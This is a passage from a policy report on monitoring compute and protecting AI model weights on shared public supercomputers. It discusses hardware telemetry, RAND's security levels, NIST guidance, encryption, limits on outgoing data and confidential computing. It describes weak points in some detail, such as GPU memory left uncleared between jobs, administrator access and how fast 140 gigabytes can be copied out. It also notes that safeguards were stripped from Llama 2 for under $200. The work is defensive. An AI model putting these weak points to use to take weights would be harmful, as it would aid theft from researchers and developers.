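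Some researchers want chips to provide evidence that their owners cannot fake. O'Gara and colleagues describe hardware that could report how much computing a training run used, which chips were connected, and where they were. Chips could also require a valid licence to work. Such a system must resist physical tampering by skilled attackers and avoid leaking its owner's secrets, and both problems remain unsolved. For telemetry, Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements: readings that software cannot alter, a digital signature showing which chip they came from, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

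Baker and colleagues combine such chips with five other sources of evidence: devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower reports, staff interviews, and the work of intelligence agencies. They expect determined states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

These proposals concern much larger operations than most academic projects. Baker and colleagues consider operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. O'Gara and colleagues think oversight should concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models, and that it is less practical and less desirable for start-ups and academic researchers. A public network that trusts its sites can do most of its monitoring with existing counters. Special hardware would be more useful where the network buys time from private operators,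 as EuroHPC plans to do with the AI Gigafactories, because the central office has no direct control over those operators' readings.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them nearly ready to use, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to one another. Members of a research team usually know what they are training and why. A network could give them a confidential contact outside their university, since a graduate student may be reluctant to report a supervisor to the department that employs them both.

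## How well can model weights be protected on shared machines?

Monitoring can show that a job is training a model, but it does not stop anyone from copying the model's weights. A well-run research machine can protect the weights from other users and casual intruders. It is much harder to protect them from the site's own administrators or from an intruder who has gained administrator rights. Most measures that would help also restrict what researchers can run and how fast they can move data.

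### Where copies of the weights end up

During training, a model's weights sit in GPU memory, and the program regularly writes checkpoints to shared storage. On some machines, it first writes them to fast disks in or near the compute nodes, and they are later copied to shared storage. After training, the team may download the finished model or move it to long-term storage. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes project storage that keeps data for years and archives that keep it for decades.

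| Copy | Who can usually read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | The job's user, administrators and possibly the GPU's next user | Until the site clears the GPU or another job overwrites the data |
| Fast disks in or near the nodes | The job's user and administrators | Usually not long after the job ends |
| Checkpoints on shared storage | The user, anyone with the user's permission, and administrators | Until the user or the site deletes them |
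| Backups and archives | Administrators and the users who stored the data | Years or decades |
| A copy in transit | Whoever controls either end, and eavesdroppers if nobody encrypted it | Seconds to hours |
| The researcher's own machines | The researcher, often the university's IT staff, and any intruder there | Indefinitely |

A GPU does not erase its memory when one job ends and another begins, because it cannot detect a change of user. Guo and colleagues recommend that sites reset GPUs between jobs.

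On shared storage, file permissions are often all that keeps users out of each other's files, and administrators can ignore them. Guo and colleagues warn that, on some systems, having administrator rights on one compute node amounts to having them everywhere. A file's name, size and date can reveal that a valuable model exists, even to someone who cannot open the file.

The last row is the hardest for a site to control. Isambard-AI's users have to make their own backups, so a careful researcher there will keep the weights on at least one computer that Bristol doesn't manage. AI companies have had the same problem. Their researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. A thief needs only one copy and will presumably look for the least protected one.

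### How long a theft would take

A connection at 10 gigabits a second, a common speed in supercomputer storage, could carry the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model in just under two minutes. At 100 gigabits a second it would take about 11 seconds, and over a home broadband line at 100 megabits a second, about three hours. Real transfers are slower, but even at a tenth of its full speed, the 100-gigabit connection would take less than two minutes.

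Such a transfer is ordinary on a research network. If each of the crop-pest model's 134 million training images were one megabyte, the training data would be nearly a thousand times as large as this example's weights. An alarm for every transfer above 100 gigabytes would mostly flag legitimate work.

The largest commercial models are somewhat easier to defend. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that their weights run to terabytes, so they are hard to take out unnoticed and impossible to memorise or pass on in conversation. Most academic models are much smaller, so their size protects them less. The time needed to copy the weights also matters, because staff tend to notice intruders late. At Fugaku, the first warning came after two days, by which time an intruder could have copied a typical academic model many times over.

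### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), identified about 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights. It also set out the five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, fairly regular updates |
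| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few central copies, access only through restricted software, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
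| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

An open research site could probably meet SL1 and much of SL2, though SL2 does not cover insiders. Isambard-AI's short-lived certificates, separate administrator roles and external log store already match or exceed several of the measures listed for those levels. But SL2 requires an organisation to keep weights off local devices and monitor the copies on its network, while Bristol's users have to move their weights off the system. SL2 also requires qualified staff at all hours, and the European federation EGI measures its sites' response times in normal working hours.

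SL3 conflicts with the purpose of an open machine. At that level, people use the weights only through a software interface that makes copying difficult, and the code behind it has to be minimal and well tested. But a research site exists to run code that its users have just written. The site could still build a separate section with fixed software for a few sensitive models, and that section might reach SL3.

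Investigators attributed the 2004 wave of attacks to one teenager, which is a reason for caution even about the lower security levels. Sites have become more secure since then, but attackers also have better tools. If AI lets a small group do work that once needed a large one, a site that could withstand moderate professional efforts in 2024 may not withstand them now.

RAND reports that the experts it consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. An academic team may already be that small, but the count also includes the computing site's administrators.

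### What newer work adds

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that proven technology could be used to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design strictly separates parts of the system, connects them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proof to check critical components. Its fixed software and limited connections make it unsuitable for most purposes, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

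Training is harder to isolate because researchers keep changing the code. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from a non-profit task force, propose keeping weights in enclaves, each in one building, on a network with no outside connection. Anyone moving more data than the enclave's limit allowed would have to carry it on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this might make training across several locations infeasible. A federation whose members share large training jobs would have to stop doing so for any model protected this way.

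The draft is meant for companies facing attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Few university models would attract such an attack. For a public network, the draft's useful principle is to keep the most sensitive weights in a small, closed area and leave the rest of the machine open.

A thief may also not need the weights if they can steal the methods and know-how that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to cover these. They are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. Universities exist partly to encourage such conversations, so a public network is unlikely to keep methods secret for long.

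### Zones and government guidance

NIST's 2024 guide divides a supercomputer into four zones. Users enter through the access zone, which contains the login nodes, web portals and machines for transferring data. Their jobs run in the computing zone and their files are kept in the storage zone. Administrators run the system from the management zone. Separate networks connect the zones, so a fault or an intruder in one does not automatically reach the others.

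NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft set of detailed controls, specifies who may enter each zone. Only administrators may log in to the management and storage zones. Users can open their files from other zones but cannot log in to the storage servers. They may use only the compute nodes the scheduler has assigned them. Administrators need an approved route to the management zone that is separate from the users' route. This rule addresses the kind of weakness that let an intruder into Fugaku's management network.

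The final version of NIST's overlay (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, adapts 60 controls to supercomputers, starting from NIST's "moderate" set, the middle of three. By comparison, RAND's SL4 calls for compliance with a US government cloud standard at its "high" setting. A site that followed NIST's overlay would be better protected than most of the sites in the 2004 and 2020 attacks, but it should not expect to keep out a determined state.

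The draft notes that a system shared by multiple tenants may need its own overlay, and every machine in a public network is shared. It also ranks the management zone first for logging, then access, then storage and computing, because logs on a supercomputer can grow large enough to slow the machine. That order makes sense for catching intruders early. But an investigator checking whether someone read a particular checkpoint needs storage logs, so a site with private models should keep detailed logs for at least the folders that contain them.

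### Separating users from one another

The supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research laboratory, has gone further than most in keeping users apart. It changed its machine so that each user seems to be alone on it. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) explain in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* that they did not rely on users to write secure code because every user writes software, few are trained in security, and new students arrive each autumn.

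1. Users cannot see one another's programs or queued jobs, which might reveal a project's name or the location of its files.
2. Each compute node serves one user at a time, and users can log in only to nodes where they have a job running.
3. Users cannot open their home directories to others. They can share files only within an approved project group, whose leader decides who joins.
4. A change to the operating system prevents users from making a file readable by everyone, even by mistake.
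5. A firewall allows two programs to connect only if the same user runs both, or if they belong to a group that has agreed to share.
6. The scheduler assigns each GPU to one user and clears its memory after the job.

The third and fourth measures would stop a researcher from accidentally publishing a checkpoint in a folder like Isambard-AI's public one. The first was already protecting the centre's machines when a flaw in the Slurm scheduler became public in 2020, because it kept users from seeing the information that the flaw exposed.

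Prout and colleagues list the remaining leaks, which include file names in shared temporary folders and some direct communication over the machine's fast internal network. They built the system themselves and report no outside test of it. Some users also find the approved groups bureaucratic. These drawbacks are modest, and the measures slow computing only slightly, so most public sites could adopt several of them. None of the measures would stop an administrator, or an intruder with administrator rights, from reading a model.

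### Encryption and who holds the keys

Many supercomputers encrypt their storage, but usually with keys that the site holds. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but it doesn't separate users, because the system decrypts files for anyone with permission to open them. If each user or project has its own key and the site does not hold a copy, even an administrator who copies a checkpoint gets unreadable data. Guo and colleagues recommend this kind of finer-grained protection where possible.

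Someone then has to look after the key. If a doctoral student leaves with the only copy, the project loses the model. A university could keep a spare, but its key store would then become a target. RAND's SL5 allows no spare keys, and that rule would cause many accidental losses in a community where projects last three to twelve months.

Encrypting stored files does not protect the weights during training either. The GPUs cannot train on encrypted weights, so the job must decrypt them, and an administrator of the compute node can then read them in memory.

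### Limiting what can leave

If weights can only leave slowly, staff have time to notice a theft. RAND includes hardware limits on outgoing data in SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit that would hold even if every other defence failed. If a site limited each project to sending out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 14 days to remove the 140-gigabyte model, instead of two minutes.

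The same limit would severely hamper ordinary science. A climate group with 10 terabytes of results would wait 1,000 days for them. Research networks are built to move large amounts of data quickly, and many sites leave conventional firewalls off their data-transfer machines because firewalls slow them down. The experts in RAND's study argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and damaging.

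Both sides may be right about different machines. A service that only answers questions with a trained model sends out little more than text, so a tight limit on outgoing data would hardly affect its users. On a general supercomputer, a site could apply the limit only to projects that have asked for protection, and could require a second person to approve any large transfer. Even then, the limit would protect only the copies stored at the site.

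### Confidential computing

Confidential computing addresses the gap that encrypted storage leaves open. It works roughly as follows.

1. The chip contains a secret key that identifies it and that no software can read.
2. When a job starts, the chip records which software is running and signs that record. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The owner of the weights checks the attestation and sends the decryption key only if the software is the expected version.
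4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its own protected memory and encrypts anything that leaves it.

An administrator can still start, stop or delete the job but should not be able to read the model. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that the technology was not yet ready for production.

Hardware protection for model weights still had gaps in 2026. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200s in RIKEN's Rikyu, depend on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate their memory. An attacker who defeated that processor's protection might therefore reach the GPU as well. Vendors of commercial products also do not promise protection against physical attacks, so weights are less secure against someone who can handle the hardware. An attacker might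 also combine several permitted operations to get data out. A research design called Ascend-CC leaves the main processor out of the trusted part of the system, which might solve the first problem.

Large training jobs are harder to protect than small ones. Weights and intermediate results pass between GPUs, so the hardware has to encrypt those links too. Researchers will want to know how much this slows training. Prout and colleagues cite slowdowns of 15 to 40 per cent from other security measures, the fixes for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws. Guo and colleagues advise sites to measure how much each security tool slows their systems before adopting it, which a public network could do with a sample of its own jobs.

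Attestation also shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. If a researcher's training script, or a library it uses, sends the weights elsewhere, the chip will still protect the program while it leaks them. Confidential computing is therefore most useful with a small, fixed program that many people have checked. A site could still use attestation to confirm that a secret job was running an approved program, although this would reveal little about the data inside.

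### Secure research environments

Hospitals and statistical agencies often let researchers analyse confidential records without taking them away. The researcher works inside a closed environment, usually with no open internet connection, and staff check the results before releasing them. NAIRR Secure is exploring such environments.

The arrangement also protects a trained model while it stays inside the environment. Checking whether the model is safe to take out is difficult. A checker can see whether a table of averages identifies a patient, but nobody can read 140 gigabytes of numbers to see what the model has memorised. Staff can test the model with questions, though finding no patient data would not prove that it has memorised none. For a model trained on patient records, the cautious choice is to leave the weights in the environment and let approved people use them there.

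In Britain, Isambard-AI's zero-trust design would be a good starting point for such a service. But its ordinary users can take their files out whenever they like, so a secure section would need different rules for storage and transfers. It would also need staff to check outgoing results, and a network that promises start-ups quick access might struggle to pay those staff.

### An interface instead of the weights

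Researchers often don't need a copy of a model to study or use it. In June 2022, before the American network existed, Heim and Anderljung (2022), both at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, advised its planners in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. They proposed a platform where researchers could use their computing allocation to query large models through an interface. The network would host some of the models, and companies or agencies would host others.

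The platform would also let users adapt models to new tasks, examine how they work inside and compare several at once. Most models would be easy to use, but researchers would have to apply for those with a high potential for misuse, and staff would watch for suspicious activity. Heim and Anderljung suggested starting with models that academics wanted to share with one another, since companies would be harder to persuade.

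The approach can save a lot of money. Training Google's PaLM model cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million, while Heim and Anderljung thought that a study of anti-Muslim bias in another large model, GPT-3, had probably needed less than $100 of computing. Users also never receive the weights, so they can't copy them to laptops or leave them in forgotten checkpoints. This provides the restricted access that RAND's SL3 requires and that an open supercomputer cannot offer.

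An interface has its own drawbacks. The host must keep the models running and support each kind of experiment that researchers want. The platform may not allow an unusual experiment, and research on a model's inner workings can require access to almost everything the weights contain. The platform would also hold many valuable models in one place, so a single break-in could expose them all. Users might also reproduce part of a model by collecting many of its answers, which is why RAND's SL3 limits how many requests one set of credentials can make.

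The second part of the advice was to require more review for projects that received more computing. Heim and Anderljung defended computing as a rough guide to a model's possible impact, but also suggested stricter rules for fields such as health care. On a public network, a project's field may be a better guide than its computing to how much protection its weights need, because many large language models have equals that anyone can already download.

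### Which weights deserve protection?

Most academic teams intend to publish their models, so critics can reasonably ask why a public network should spend money guarding them. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US Commerce Department agency's study of open models, argues that open weights let universities and non-profits do safety research, find weaknesses and check developers' claims. A network that restricted access to every model would lose much of this benefit and gain little, because a thief has no reason to steal a file that is about to be published.

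Secrecy matters for a minority of models:

- **Models trained on confidential records.** Their weights may reveal something about the people in the data, and patients have not agreed to publication.
- **Models that could help someone cause serious harm.** NTIA singles out biological design tools, which could generate new information instead of repeating what is already available, and considers them worth attention at any size if they are capable enough.
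- **Start-ups' private models.** A young company that trains on a public machine may own little else of value.
- **Models on loan.** A company may let academics study unreleased weights on condition that nobody else gets them.
- **Models whose makers have not yet decided.** A team that plans to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it needs to keep that choice open.

The last group is easy to overlook. Nobody can recall weights once they spread, and a thief can remove many of a developer's built-in safeguards. NTIA cites a study in which researchers did this to one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A team can always publish later, so it loses little by protecting a doubtful model for a few months. If the tests show that the model adds nothing to what people can already download, the team has no further reason to protect it.

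Published models need a different kind of protection, against tampering. An intruder who alters the weights before release could harm everyone who downloads them. The usual defence is a digital fingerprint, which reveals any change to the file. If the team records the fingerprint somewhere the intruder cannot reach, users can check that they have the genuine model. Every project could do this at almost no cost.

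A network could sort projects at the application stage by asking whether the team will publish the weights, what data it will use and what a thief could do with the model. It would then reserve its protected section for the few projects that need it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared systems of security rules in seven sectors, including nuclear power and health care, and found that such systems need clear requirements, checks on compliance, penalties, and an organisation with the authority and staff to run them. A public funder can already penalise a project effectively by withdrawing its computing time. It would have to add the compliance checks, because asking sites and teams to assess themselves would not reveal a checkpoint on somebody's laptop.

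Projects have to be sorted into protected and ordinary sections before training starts. A team that discovers halfway through a run that its model is dangerous may already have left a dozen checkpoints on ordinary storage and a copy or two at home, and moving the project to a protected section will not secure those copies.
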